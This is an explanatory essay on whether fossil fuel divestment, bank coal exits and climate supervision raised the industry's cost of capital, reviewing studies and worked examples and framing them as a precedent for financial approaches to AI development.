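# Climate finance as a precedent for steering capital away from a risky industry

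## How dearer capital is meant to shrink an industry

Coal, oil and gas companies spend heavily on finding deposits, digging or drilling, and building pipelines, ports and power stations long before they sell anything. Part of that money comes from banks and investors. Since about 2012 campaigners, followed by some banks, investors and central banks, have tried to make it scarcer or more expensive. The campaigners hope to slow climate change by shrinking the industry's investment, either alongside taxes and bans on its products or, where governments will not act, instead of them. The Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, gave the effort official backing by calling for finance flows consistent with low emissions. Proposals to slow or shape the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through investors, lenders and financial supervisors would use much the same methods, and the climate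 effort has run long enough for researchers to measure its effects.

The main levers, with the dates when they came into use, are:

- Share divestment, from 2011: universities, churches and pension funds sell, or refuse to hold, fossil fuel companies' shares or bonds for reasons other than expected return.
- Coal exit policies, from the mid-2010s: individual banks publish rules that limit or end their finance for coal mining or coal power.
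- The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), from 2017: central banks and supervisors work together, voluntarily, on climate risk.
- Climate stress tests, from about 2020: supervisors estimate banks' losses under a set of climate scenarios.
- The Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA), 2021 to October 2025: a UN-backed group of banks pledged to align their lending with climate goals.

Central banks and supervisors describe their role more cautiously than campaigners do. Their stated concern is transition risk, the risk that climate policy, new technology or changing demand will cause losses for a firm or its lenders. More expensive credit for fossil fuels would be a by-product of managing that risk.

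### Equity, debt and the cost of capital

A company can raise money as equity or as debt. Equity comes from shareholders, who own the company. They get a claim on future profits and a vote at the annual meeting, but no promised payment. Debt is money that the company must repay with interest. It can be a bank loan or a bond, which investors can trade. Lenders are paid before shareholders, so they usually accept a lower return.

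A company's cost of capital is the return it must offer shareholders and lenders to obtain their money, and so the least a new project must earn. It is the average of the returns the two groups require, weighted by the share of funds each provides. If a company gets 60% of its funds from shareholders, who want 9% a year, and 40% from lenders, who want 4%, its cost of capital, ignoring tax, is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4, or 7%. Financiers measure small changes in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point, so a move from 7% to 8% is 100 basis points.

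A company raises money by selling new shares and bonds in the primary market. Investors then trade them with each other in the secondary market, which includes stock exchanges, and the company receives nothing from those trades. When a university sells its shares in an oil company, another investor buys them, and the oil company's cash does not change.

The sale can still hurt the company indirectly, as Berk and van Binsbergen describe in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. If enough investors sell, the share price has to fall until others are willing to buy. The new buyers pay less for the same expected profits and therefore earn a higher return, which the company must now offer to raise money. Plantinga and Scholtens (2023) explain in *The finance perspective on fossil fuel divestment* that the remaining investors demand a higher return because a smaller group has to carry all of the industry's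 risk, and each member wants compensation for the larger share.

### One project at two prices

Consider a project that costs 100 today and pays 10 a year for 20 years. The payments add up to 200, but money due later is worth less than money in hand. At a cost of capital of 7%, the first payment of 10 is worth 9.35 today, because 9.35 invested at 7% grows to 10 in a year. The twentieth payment is worth only 2.58. The value of all twenty is

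10 × (1 − 1.07⁻²⁰) / 0.07 = 105.9

which exceeds the cost of 100, so the project goes ahead. At 8% the same sum gives 98.2, and the company drops the project. The project itself is the same in both cases, with the same geology and the same customers.

The switch comes at a cost of capital of about 7.75%. For the company described above to reach that level, shareholders would have to raise their required return from 9% to 10.25%, or lenders would have to raise theirs from 4% to nearly 5.9%. A rise of half a basis point, from 7% to 7.005%, takes only about 0.04 off the project's value. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that divestment has added roughly half a basis point to the cost of capital of the US firms it targets.

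The effect of a given rise in the cost of capital also depends on the project. One that costs 100 and pays 15 a year for 20 years is worth 158.9 at 7% and 147.3 at 8%, and is worth building until the cost of capital nears 14%. A higher cost of capital therefore stops marginal projects but not very profitable ones. It also reduces the value of slow projects more than that of quick ones. When the rate rises from 7% to 8%, a project that pays 25 a year for five years loses only 2.7 in value, while one that pays 10 a year for 20 years loses 7.8.

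That last difference can work against the climate. The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks energy spending for its member governments. Its *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) reports that clean energy projects are generally more sensitive to long-term interest rates than other energy assets, because they need most of their money at the start and earn it back over decades. A general rise in interest rates therefore tends to hurt wind and solar farms more than oil wells, so a lever meant to shrink the fossil fuel industry has to raise the cost of capital for fossil fuels in particular.

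Lenders can also constrain an industry through rationing, which means refusing to lend at any price. A bank with a coal exit policy turns a coal company away instead of raising its rate from 6% to 9%. The discounting arithmetic then no longer matters, because even the project worth 158.9 fails if the company cannot raise the initial 100. Plantinga and Scholtens note that a boycott of newly issued shares can leave a project short of funds and force the company to cancel it. Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that this happens often, because a project that promises more than its cost of capital attracts investors who don't share the boycotters' scruples, and they see an ample supply of such investors.

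### Where fossil fuel companies get their money

Rationing depends on who supplies the money. *The city never sleeps* (Cojoianu, Hoepner and colleagues, 2021) covers more than 840,000 deals that investment banks arranged between 2000 and 2018, about 32,500 of them for fossil fuel companies. Of the new money that those companies raised in 2018, 66% came from syndicated loans, 29% from bonds and 5% from new shares. In a syndicated loan, several banks lend together under one contract, which lets them fund a pipeline or a gas terminal that would be too big or too risky for any one of them.

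The divestment campaign started with shares instead, largely because university endowments own shares. On these figures, a campaign that wants to cut off new money would do better to approach banks and bond buyers. *Divestment*, a 2020 report for the University of Cambridge by Quigley, Bugden and Odgers, adds that bonds reach further than shares, because state-owned oil companies sell bonds to outside investors but few or no shares.

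The percentages cover only money that companies raise from outsiders. An established oil company can also spend its retained profits, which are earnings it has not paid out to shareholders. High energy prices after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine increased these profits. According to National Sustainability News' *Who invests and who pays?*, fossil fuel companies used the period to pay down debt to an average of 40% of their funding, compared with 45% for the energy sector as a whole, and financed their investment mainly from retained earnings. The IEA counts retained profits as equity and so finds that fossil fuel supply relies more on equity than clean energy does. Including retained profits can make an industry that looked 95% dependent on debt look mostly funded by its owners.

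Some of the largest companies have cash to spare. Energy Aspects' *IECs earnings show the shift back to oil and gas* (2025) reports that the major international oil companies spent more on dividends and share buybacks than on capital investment in every quarter of 2024. If banks refused such a company new loans, it could trim its payouts to shareholders and keep drilling.

A higher price of capital should still affect a company that funds itself from retained profits, at least in theory. Those profits belong to the shareholders, and if they could earn 8% elsewhere at the same risk, managers who put 100 of their money into a project worth 98.2 are wasting it. Managers may not reason this way in practice. Rationing mainly affects companies without retained profits to draw on, such as small producers and firms set up to build a single mine or power station, which matters for coal.

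### What has to happen in between

For any of these levers to reduce the amount of fossil fuel that people burn, a chain of events has to run to its end:

1. Investors or lenders withdraw capital.
2. Others do not replace it.
3. The company's cost of capital rises, or its funding falls.
4. The company invests less.
5. Output does not simply move to another owner or another country.

A break at any point leaves emissions roughly where they were.

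Even the withdrawal of capital is smaller than it can appear. Quigley and colleagues count 1,195 institutions, worth a combined $14.14 trillion, that had made full or partial divestment commitments by May 2020. That total includes all of the institutions' money, most of which was never in fossil fuels, and some institutions kept part of their fossil fuel investments. Cambridge was on the list because it had excluded coal and tar sands, but it still had 2.8% of its endowment in fossil fuel companies at the end of 2019.

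Capital substitution is the replacement of departing investors or lenders by others who will fund the same company. Syndicated lending makes it easy because the banks already in a syndicate know the borrower, and a newcomer can rely on their experience. *The challenge of phasing-out fossil fuel finance in the banking sector* (Rickman, Falkenberg and colleagues, 2024) tracks $7.1 trillion of fossil fuel loans and bonds from 709 banks between 2010 and 2021. After the Paris Agreement, UBS, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank and Norway's DNB each cut their average yearly fossil fuel lending by more than 40%, while three Japanese and two Canadian banks each raised theirs by more than 25%. Total fossil fuel financing was $592 billion in 2021, compared with a yearly average of $584 billion from 2010 to 2016.

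Rickman and colleagues then built a simple model of the lending network to find when banks' departures would start to reduce lending. Banks leave one after another, and any remaining bank can take over their share of a deal, up to a cap on how fast its own fossil fuel lending can grow in a year. The first departures have almost no effect, because the remaining banks can still lend more. Past a tipping point, they reach their caps and deals begin to fail. If the cap is tight enough, each dollar a bank withdraws then takes more than a dollar out of the industry, because a failed deal also loses the other banks' contributions. The model is deliberately crude. It treats coal, oil and gas alike, and assumes that banks leave completely. But it gives a reason to expect little from voluntary exits while other banks remain free to lend more.

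Even if a company loses funding and cuts its investment, its rivals may fill the gap, and in oil most of those rivals are state-owned. According to the IEA's *The Oil and Gas Industry in Net Zero Transitions* (2023), the majors, the big listed companies that campaigners usually name, account for less than 13% of the world's oil and gas production and reserves. National oil companies account for more than half of production. Quigley and colleagues think these companies would probably raise their output, at least in the short term, to offset a cut by listed companies. They also point out that listed companies drill, transport and refine for the state-owned ones, so the two groups are not entirely separate.

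Coal has a similar geography. The IEA expects investment in coal supply to reach $180 billion in 2026, the most since 2012, with nearly 70% of it in China. A large part of the industry therefore raises its money in places where Western campaigners have little influence, though these figures don't prove that Western restrictions pushed mining eastwards.

### Separating finance from everything else

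When investment does fall, it is hard to tell whether finance was the cause. Worldwide investment in oil supply fell by 6% in 2025, and the IEA expects a third consecutive annual fall in 2026, to below $500 billion. It traces more than half of the 2025 fall to US companies, mainly shale producers, which kept favouring dividends and buybacks over drilling even as their income dropped. War in the Middle East has driven oil prices up in 2026, but the IEA cites doubt about how long the high prices will last, long project cycles and a shortage of offshore rigs as reasons for the expected fall. Interest rates also climbed steeply in 2022 and eased in 2025, and long-term borrowing costs rose again after the war began.

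The effect of climate policy is even harder to separate from that of divestment, because policy tends to be strict in the same countries where divestment is popular. *Does the fossil fuel divestment movement impact new oil and gas fundraising?* (Cojoianu, Ascui and colleagues, 2021) compared 33 countries from 2000 to 2015 and found that more divestment pledges in a country were associated with less new capital for its oil and gas companies, especially where environmental policy was stricter. Lenders may have been responding to the pledges, to the policy, or to the public mood behind both. Capital could also move to oil and gas companies in other countries over the same years. One of the study's co-authors said in a statement from the University of Edinburgh Business School (2021) that global finance for oil and gas had grown by more than 8% a year since the divestment movement began in 2008.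 The later study of financial centres found no effect of pledges at the city level.

Studies also differ over what they call brown, the usual label for firms with high greenhouse gas emissions (green firms have low ones). Two papers can therefore disagree about the cost of being brown only because they studied different firms. *The city never sleeps* defines the fossil fuel sector by industry codes and includes gas-fired power stations and makers of drilling equipment. Berk and van Binsbergen count about a quarter of US firms as targets of socially conscious investors, far more than the fossil fuel industry alone. *Financed Emissions and Banks’ Lending Portfolios* (Allman, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) calls a bank brown if energy companies took an above-median share of its lending before the Paris Agreement.

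Researchers most often separate overlapping causes using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar group that was not. Suppose that banks with a coal policy cut their coal lending from 100 to 70, while similar banks without one cut theirs from 100 to 85. The coal price and interest rates affected both groups, so researchers attribute 15 of the 30-point fall to these shared causes and the other 15 to the policy. This works only if lending by both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, which nobody can observe directly.

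Allman and colleagues apply the method to 233 banks in 40 countries from 2010 to 2023, comparing brown banks with green banks before and after the Paris Agreement. They measure financed emissions, the share of a borrower's emissions attributed to the bank that funds it. After the agreement, brown banks cut the financed emissions of their new loans to energy companies by about 20% for borrowers they had not recently lent to, but made no comparable change for established clients.

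Capital substitution can make this method badly overstate a policy's effect. If banks with a coal policy cut their lending from 100 to 85, and banks without one take on all the dropped clients and go from 100 to 115, the estimated effect is 30, the gap between a fall of 15 and a rise of 15. Yet the coal industry has borrowed as much as before. Researchers can detect this only by following the borrowers as well as the banks.

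## What selling fossil fuel shares did to the cost of equity

Selling shares, the oldest of these methods, affects a company's cost of equity, the part of its cost of capital set by the return shareholders require. How far a sale raises that cost depends on how reluctant other investors are to hold more of the shares. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate the increase at roughly half a basis point, using a model simple enough to work through by hand. Defenders of divestment mostly accept the arithmetic but object to what the model leaves out.

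### Two groups of investors

The model covers a single period. Investors choose between clean shares, dirty shares and a safe asset, and can lend or borrow at the safe asset's fixed rate. Each maximises the expected return minus k times the variance (the square of volatility), where k is the strength of their dislike of variance and is the same for everyone. Some investors, who together own a fraction γ of all wealth, refuse to hold dirty shares, while the rest are willing to hold them. Dirty shares make up a fraction d of the market's value, and their returns have a correlation of ρ with those of clean shares.

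The effect on dirty firms can be calculated in five steps, using Berk and van Binsbergen's values (d = 27%, γ = 2%, ρ = 0.93) and assuming that clean and dirty shares are equally volatile.

1. Before anyone divests, all investors hold the same mix of shares, which is the whole market. Each 100 of wealth includes 27 of dirty shares.
2. After the sale, ordinary investors must hold all the dirty shares with only 98% of the wealth. Each 100 of their wealth now includes 27/0.98, or 27.55. In general the extra holding is d × γ/(1 − γ).
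3. The extra 0.55 adds risk, but ordinary investors can shed most of it. They sell 0.51 of clean shares (0.93 × 0.55) to the divestors, who want replacements for what they gave up. What remains is the part of the dirty shares' movement that clean shares do not share, a fraction 1 − ρ² of their variance.
4. Investors of this kind require an extra return of 2k for each unit of variance that they add to their portfolio. The required return on dirty shares therefore rises by 2k × (variance of dirty shares) × (1 − ρ²) × d × γ/(1 − γ).
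5. Nobody can observe k directly. But when everyone held the whole market, the market risk premium, the extra return that shares offer over the safe asset, had to equal 2k times the market's variance. If dirty shares are about as volatile as the market, the two variances cancel.

That leaves

rise in required return ≈ market risk premium × (1 − ρ²) × d × γ/(1 − γ)

Berk and van Binsbergen arrive at the same four terms but define the left-hand side slightly differently, as the change in the gap between the returns on dirty and clean shares. In the simple version, divestors want to buy exactly as many clean shares as ordinary investors want to sell, so the required return on clean shares does not change and the two definitions give the same number. The full model also allows share prices to change each portfolio's beta, a measure of how strongly it moves with the market, but they show that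 this correction is too small to matter.

### Putting in the numbers

For the market risk premium they take the historical 6%. They count as clean the companies in the FTSE USA 4Good index, which selects large US companies on social and environmental criteria, and as dirty the rest of the parent FTSE USA index. That gives the 27% and, over five years of returns, the correlation of 0.93. The 2% is the share of mutual fund money in ESG funds. Multiplying out,

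6% × 0.135 × 27% × 0.0204 = 0.0045%

or a little under 0.45 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen report 0.44, presumably from unrounded inputs. The same formula gives the following results for larger groups of divestors:

| Share of wealth that divests | γ/(1 − γ) | Rise in dirty firms' required return |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.45 basis points |
| 10% | 0.11 | 2.4 basis points |
| 33% | 0.49 | 11 basis points |
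| 50% | 1.00 | 22 basis points |
| 82% | 4.56 | 100 basis points |

The 33% row is the highest industry estimate of how much money follows ESG criteria. The last row matches the paper's finding that divestors would need more than 80% of the market to make a real difference. A rise of one percentage point is about equal to the gap that companies themselves report between green and brown firms, discussed in the next section. The company in the earlier example gave up its marginal project once shareholders required a return 1.25 points higher. With these inputs, divestors would have to hold about 85% of all wealth to cause an increase that large.

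Changing the other inputs barely changes the result. If only shares that no socially conscious mutual fund owns count as dirty, d falls to 18% and ρ to 0.8, and the required return rises by 0.79 basis points. Even if clean shares were no substitute for dirty ones, with ρ at zero, investors holding 2% of wealth could raise the required return by only 3.3 basis points.

Narrowing the target to coal, oil and gas reduces d, which lowers the estimate, but it also reduces the correlation with the rest of the market, which raises it. If fossil fuel companies make up 5% of the market, have a correlation of 0.6 with the rest and are one and a half times as volatile as the market, the cost of equity rises by about 0.9 basis points. The estimate therefore stays small even under a narrower definition than Berk and van Binsbergen's.

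The 2% may even be too high for fossil fuels. In *Divestment From Fossil Fuels*, Trouvé and Naef used some 30 million recorded positions, rather than pledges, to track who owned shares in 312 large fossil fuel companies from 2004 to 2021. Certain religious bodies, universities and public funds had sold shares. Among large investors in general, very few had permanently reduced their holdings, and most short-term selling followed a recession or a drop in the oil price. The data are unreliable for small holders, because an investor whose stake falls below the reporting threshold looks the same as one that has sold everything. They are more reliable for the giant asset managers, whose decisions would matter most.

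### What the model takes for granted

In the model, every ordinary investor will buy more dirty shares for a slightly better return. In real markets, a lot of money does not respond this way, because index funds hold whatever is in the index and many pension funds have rules about how much they may put in each industry. If only a tenth of ordinary wealth is free to respond, that tenth has to absorb all the sales. The cost of equity then rises about ten times as much, by between 4 and 5 basis points, which is still far from enough to stop a project.

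The model also leaves out rationing, which is one reason its result does not apply to bank exits from coal. It also fixes each group of companies' total payout in advance. Divestors in the model therefore only buy and sell risk, and divestment cannot change what a company earns by putting off customers and recruits or by encouraging governments to tax it.

Older theory had reached a similar conclusion with a lower threshold. *The Impact of Divestment Announcements on the Share Price* (Dordi and Weber, 2019) draws on two earlier theoretical papers for the view that at least 20% of all managed assets would have to leave before share prices reacted directly.

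### A test on an ethical index

Berk and van Binsbergen then looked for the effect in market data. Funds that track the FTSE USA 4Good index have to buy a company's shares when it joins the index and sell them when it is dropped. Vanguard runs one of these funds, the largest social index fund in the world. If socially conscious investing affects the cost of equity, a company's share price should jump when it joins the index and fall when it is dropped.

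The study used quarterly returns from 2002 to 2021 and separated the effect of joining or leaving the ethical index from that of joining or leaving its parent index. Joining the ethical index was associated with a price rise of 24 basis points, or about a quarter of one percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Dividing a price change by the share's duration, a measure of how far its price moves when the required return changes, gives the change in the required return. With a duration of 25 years, a price rise of 24 basis points implies a fall of about one basis point in the required return. The average returns of clean and dirty shares were also almost the same, and which was higher depended on the specification.

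The test agrees with the model, but it was almost certain to because the funds were so small. The Vanguard fund held about $12 billion in 2021, roughly 0.02% of a US share market worth about $50 trillion. All ESG index funds together had just passed $200 billion, or 0.4%. The result is good evidence that this amount of money made no visible difference. It has little bearing on what a third or half of the market could do, and the formula is the only guide to that.

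### Share prices when investors announce that they are leaving

Other researchers looked at the days when institutions announced that they would divest. An event study of this kind first estimates how a share's return normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return predicted from the market's movement. The estimated effect is the sum of the abnormal returns over a few days around the event, averaged over companies and events.

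Dordi and Weber measured share price changes around 24 divestment announcements between 2012 and 2015 for 199 of the largest listed holders of coal, oil and gas reserves. The shares fell 0.127% more than expected on the day of the announcement and 0.327% more than expected over the three days around it. From ten trading days before the announcement to ten after, they fell 0.792% more than expected, but that result was not statistically significant.

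Results for individual events varied widely around the averages. The shares did better than expected on 11 of the 24 event days. Over the longer window, they fell by 5.9% around the Lutheran World Federation's decision in June 2015 and rose by 3.6% around the Guardian Media Group's in April. Neither institution probably had that much influence. Dordi and Weber noticed that the longer-lasting falls began with the New York climate march of September 2014, and interpreted this as a change in how investors saw divestment. But the oil price also halved between that month and January 2015. One of the largest falls, 5.7%, occurred around a Norwegian pension fund's announcement on 24 November 2014. Three days after the announcement, the oil exporters' group OPEC decided not to cut production, and the price of crude plunged.

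*Market reaction to fossil fuel divestment announcements* tries to deal with the oil price directly. It covers 116 announcements from 2014 to 2019 and 51 companies listed in the United States, with these average abnormal returns:

| Window, in trading days around the announcement | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|
| The day itself | −0.07% |
| 2 before to 2 after | −0.35% |
| 10 before to 10 after | −0.66% |
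| 2 before to 30 after | −3.53% |
| 2 before to 90 after | −5.47% |

The results for the short windows agree well with Dordi and Weber. Those for the long windows look dramatic. The study suggests that investors may need time to react to the news, but acknowledges that the sector's general decline could be responsible. The general decline is much more likely. With 116 announcements in six years, a window of 93 trading days contains about seven other announcements, so the average counts the same bad months for oil shares repeatedly. In the five-day window, the change in the oil price accounted for well over half of the variation that the study's regression explained. The statistical tests also treat nearly 5,000 pairs of company and announcement as independent observations, but oil shares tend to rise and fall together, so the results look more certain than they are.

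Announcements by US universities had weaker effects still. Fossil fuel share prices fell detectably the day before an announcement, but not over three days combined. Even so, the more a company's shares fell, the more likely it was to mention divestment in its annual filings with the US securities regulator.

### From a price fall to a cost of equity

The typical three-day fall would add about three basis points to the cost of equity if it lasted, although such falls are sometimes taken as proof that divestment makes capital more expensive. For example, a share that costs 100 and will pay 9 a year forever earns its holders 9%. If its price falls by the typical 0.327% and stays there, a new buyer earns 9.03%. The increase would be smaller for a share with growing dividends.

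Even that assumes the fall in the share price lasts. If the price recovers within a month, investors who bought at the bottom make a small one-off gain, but shareholders require the same return on the company's next project as they did before. The company loses only if it sells new shares while the price is down, and fossil fuel companies raise little of their money that way.

A share price can also fall lastingly because investors conclude that the company will earn less, perhaps as they come to expect stricter climate laws. If they now expect 8.97 a year instead of 9, the price drops to 99.67 and the required return is still 9%. The company may well invest less because its projects look less profitable, but its cost of equity has not risen. An event study cannot distinguish a fall caused by lower expected earnings from one caused by a higher required return.

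### The dispute over a carbon premium

If investors have come to require a higher return from polluters, brown shares should earn more on average than green ones over a period of years. Economists call this difference the carbon premium, and Patrick Bolton and Marcin Kacperczyk reported one in 2021. According to the summary of their work in *Voice Through Divestment* (Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo, 2023), companies with higher total emissions earned higher returns, the pattern held across all industries, and the premium grew markedly around 2015.

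Jitendra Aswani, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shiva Rajgopal replied in *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?* (2023) that the result comes from how emissions are measured. A cement maker that sells more cement also emits more, so total tonnes partly track sales, and companies with fast-growing sales tend to have good share returns regardless of investors' views on carbon. When the three researchers divided emissions by sales, the premium disappeared. Many companies do not disclose their emissions, so data vendors estimate them, largely from a company's size and industry. Aswani and his co-authors found the premium in the estimated figures but not in the disclosed ones.

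Another problem is that companies publish a year's emissions well after the year has ended. A test that pairs those emissions with returns from the same year therefore relies on information investors did not yet have, including that the company was busier than expected.

Other researchers found the opposite, that green shares have done better than brown ones in recent years. This doesn't necessarily mean that investors require lower returns from polluters. In *Sustainable Investing in Equilibrium*, Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor built a model in which green shares have lower expected returns because some investors enjoy owning them and because they protect against climate risk. Green shares can still outperform for a while if customers or investors unexpectedly develop a stronger taste for green products or shares.

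This effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose the required return on the brown share in the last example rises from 9% to 9.5%. Its price immediately falls from 100 to 94.7, and anyone who held it through that year earns only 3.7%. The share then returns 9.5% a year, but after ten years its average annual return is 8.9%, still below the original 9%. A researcher with a decade of data would conclude that brown shares had become cheaper to finance, even though the required return had risen by half a percentage point.

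The years since 2012 are an especially bad period in which to look for a carbon premium, because concern about the climate was rising and the price of oil fluctuated widely. Finding a premium would also not settle whether divestment raised the cost of equity. Campaigners asked investors to sell coal, oil and gas, but the premium that Bolton and Kacperczyk report extends to every high-emitting industry. That looks more like compensation for the risk of future climate policy than the result of a boycott.

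### Stigma, law and politics

Many campaigners would accept all of this but say that their aim was to damage the industry's reputation until governments felt able to act against it. A university or a church serves that aim better than a hedge fund, even if it has few shares to sell. The campaigners' case began with the carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit before it exceeds a given temperature limit. In 2011 the Carbon Tracker Initiative, a group of financial analysts and environmentalists, put the budget to 2050 for two degrees of warming at 565 billion tonnes, and the emissions locked in known fossil fuel reserves at 2,795 billion. About 80% of the reserves would have to stay in the ground, but investors valued the companies' shares as if all of them would be sold. Bill McKibben, the founder of the campaign group 350.org, brought these numbers to a wide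 audience in a 2012 magazine article and proposed the South African divestment campaign of the 1980s as the model.

*Divestment may burst the carbon bubble* (2019) models a share market in which investors disagree about climate policy. Those who expect no policy value a fossil fuel company on the profits from all its reserves, while those who expect policy count only the profits that fit within a carbon budget. Socially responsible investors who expect policy sell at any price, and every month some investors reconsider. With a discount rate of 7%, 50 years of reserves and a budget that allows 15 years of production, an investor who starts to expect policy values a share a third lower. A boycott by 2% of investors has a trivial effect by comparison. If divestment persuades even a few large investors that strict laws are coming, their change of belief could therefore lower share prices far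 more than the sale itself.

Becht and colleagues make a similar argument with three groups of investors: prominent institutions with moral authority but few shares, a much larger group that pays attention to what they do, and a third group that ignores them. When the prominent institutions pledge to sell, the attentive group sells too, because it reads the pledge as a sign of coming regulation or comes to share the moral view. The ordinary calculation omits these additional sales because it counts only the shares of the institutions that made the pledge.

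Becht and colleagues' leading example is Ireland. In January 2017 the Irish parliament voted for a bill requiring the state investment fund to sell its fossil fuel holdings, and in July 2018 it passed the law. The fund held €72 million of these shares, including about €1.5 million in ExxonMobil, a company worth $354 billion. Over the seven days around the first vote, the 40 US companies with the largest reserves lost 3.4% more than expected from the market's movement, or $31 billion. Around the second vote, they lost 4.1% more than expected, or $21 billion. The Irish fund held shares in only 16 of the 40. Becht and colleagues conclude, surely rightly, that the prospect of the fund's own sales cannot have caused these losses. However, their calculation adjusts for the world share index but not for the price of oil, and Brent crude fell by about 7% on 11 July 2018, the day before the law passed,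 after Libya moved to reopen its oil ports.

They also ran a broader test. From Twitter data they picked 25 days between 2014 and 2021 on which divestment went viral shortly after a pledge, and measured abnormal returns over three days for US companies:

- The campaign's named targets fell by 0.9%, a combined loss of $87 billion over the 25 episodes.
- Other coal, oil and gas companies fell by 0.4%.
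- High emitters in other industries, such as cement makers and airlines, fell by 0.2%.
- Companies with top marks for managing their environmental impact, and outside the high-emitting industries, did not move.

On 18 days when hardly anyone tweeted about divestment, the same companies showed almost no effect. The most interesting result is the fall among cement makers and airlines. Nobody had pledged to sell their shares, so selling pressure cannot explain the fall, though a general fear of climate policy can.

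There are reasons to be cautious about these findings. People tweet about divestment when the climate is already in the news, so the shares may have reacted to that news. Becht and colleagues found no rebound over the following month for the fossil fuel companies. If all 25 falls were permanent, they would have taken about a fifth off the value of the average target, which is a large effect to attribute to pledges. Prices did recover for the US companies in other high-emitting industries, and the case for a wider stigma depends on those companies. Becht and colleagues also found no fall for Australian companies, which they tentatively attribute to the strength of the country's fossil fuel lobby.

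The evidence is thinnest for the last link, from stigma to law. Countries that had committed to net-zero emissions by the end of 2021 had more divestment pledges than countries that had not, but the difference passes only a lenient statistical test. In the United States, viral pledges increased from 2014, and net-zero commitments by states, cities and companies followed from 2017. Becht and colleagues say they have not established cause. A public that worries about the climate will produce both pledges and laws, and pledges are quicker to make. Ireland adds little evidence, because the parliament that ordered the fund to divest belonged to the same political system that wrote net zero into law a few years later.

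In slides discussing an updated version of the paper, Ormazabal (2025) cites a 2020 review that found no evidence of stigma effects, and credits Becht and colleagues with supplying that evidence. Ormazabal leaves open how large these effects are compared with those of selling shares or voting, and whether they would last if the political mood changed.

The South African precedent is less encouraging than McKibben's article suggests, at least on share prices. Most studies of share prices during that campaign looked at companies that announced their own withdrawal from the country. *Market reaction to fossil fuel divestment announcements* reports that one study found that the companies' shares rose, others found that they fell, and several found no effect, partly because researchers chose different time windows and different stages of the campaign. The best-known study, by Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo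 Welch and Paul Wazzan (1999), found no effect. Apartheid still ended, so a campaign can evidently be part of a successful political movement without affecting share prices, but the share-price studies cannot show how much it contributed.

### Selling or voting

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude from their small estimate that socially conscious investors should buy shares in dirty companies and vote. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, an interview about an earlier draft, Berk points out that shareholders can often replace a company's managers without owning a majority. If all the socially conscious money, 2% of the market, went into the 18% of the market that ESG funds avoid, it would own about 11% of those companies. A stake that size could cause trouble for management at annual meetings, but it could not win votes without allies. This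 approach would also require church funds and universities to invest heavily in coal and oil.

Becht (2025) calls selling versus voting a false choice, because public departures can give the investors who stay more influence. The Irish fund had outsourced its engagement to a specialist firm, Hermes, which kept pressing fossil fuel companies on behalf of many clients after the fund sold its shares.

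Saint-Jean (2025), in *Exit or Voice?*, compared engagement with the threat to sell by classifying US mutual funds according to their holdings and votes. Engagement generally improved companies' social conduct, particularly when directors were up for re-election. The threat to sell worked mainly where the chief executive's wealth depended heavily on the share price. An executive with $100 million in company shares would lose about $330,000 in the average three-day fall that Dordi and Weber measured, and would get it back if the price recovered.

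## The cost of capital companies say they face, and how polluters respond

Managers decide whether to drill a well or build a wind farm using their own estimate of the company's cost of capital, which can differ from what economists infer from share prices. *Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2024) collected these estimates and found that since 2016 greener companies have reported a cost of capital about one percentage point lower than browner ones. This is the main evidence against the view that finance made no difference, but it does not establish that investors caused the gap or that fossil fuel companies now pay more for capital.

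### Reading earnings calls

Listed companies hold conference calls with analysts every quarter, and managers occasionally mention the company's cost of capital. Managers at Nestlé gave 7.5% in late 2006, and managers at the American oil refiner Phillips 66 gave 10% in 2022. Gormsen and colleagues searched the transcripts for keywords and, with a team of assistants, read about 110,000 paragraphs. They kept only figures that managers gave for the company as a whole, leaving out hypothetical figures, analysts' guesses and the interest rates on particular bonds. The calls run from January 2002 to June 2023 and yielded roughly 3,100 figures.

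The study sorts companies by their environmental score from MSCI, the largest provider of ESG ratings. The score covers waste, pollution and natural resources as well as climate. The final sample has 729 companies in the United States and Europe, most of them large. They produce about 27% of the emissions of companies in developed markets, counting emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy.

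Gormsen and colleagues then split each year's companies into a greener and a browner half. Until 2016 the two halves reported about the same cost of capital. After that, the gap between them averaged one percentage point and reached about two points by 2023. A separate calculation, adjusting for size, debt, valuation and beta, puts the gap between a company with the best possible score and one with the worst at 1.7 points, with a margin of error that runs from about half a point to nearly three. The same comparison gave 2.6 points in their February 2024 draft, so the evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

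Greenness ranked third, after beta and debt, among more than 150 characteristics that might predict a company's reported cost of capital. But it accounts for less than 3% of the variation in that cost among companies that reported in the same quarter.

The cost of capital that managers report to analysts is consistent with how their companies invest. A company whose reported cost of capital is one percentage point higher invests about 0.7 percentage points less each year, relative to its existing capital. Analysts also compare managers' statements with earlier ones and with the accounts, which makes misleading statements easier to detect. When the cost of capital changes, companies hardly adjust the minimum return they require from new projects in the first few years, but in the long run they adjust it by nearly the full amount of the change.

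### Different rates inside one company

Gormsen and colleagues also went through 6,800 sets of investor slides from the 200 largest energy and utility companies. They found 53, including Shell, BP, TotalEnergies and EDF, that had at some point published separate figures for different divisions. They used these figures to compare green divisions (mostly wind, solar and hydrogen) and brown ones (such as coal and oil) with neutral divisions of the same company, such as electricity grids.

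| Difference from neutral divisions, in percentage points | Green divisions | Brown divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of capital, set by the company | −0.67 | +0.11 |
| Minimum return on new projects | −4.01 | −0.05 |
| Cost of capital, set by an energy regulator | +0.50 | +0.25 |

The two negative figures for green divisions are statistically significant. The brown premium of 0.11 is significant only at a lenient threshold, and the regulators' figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

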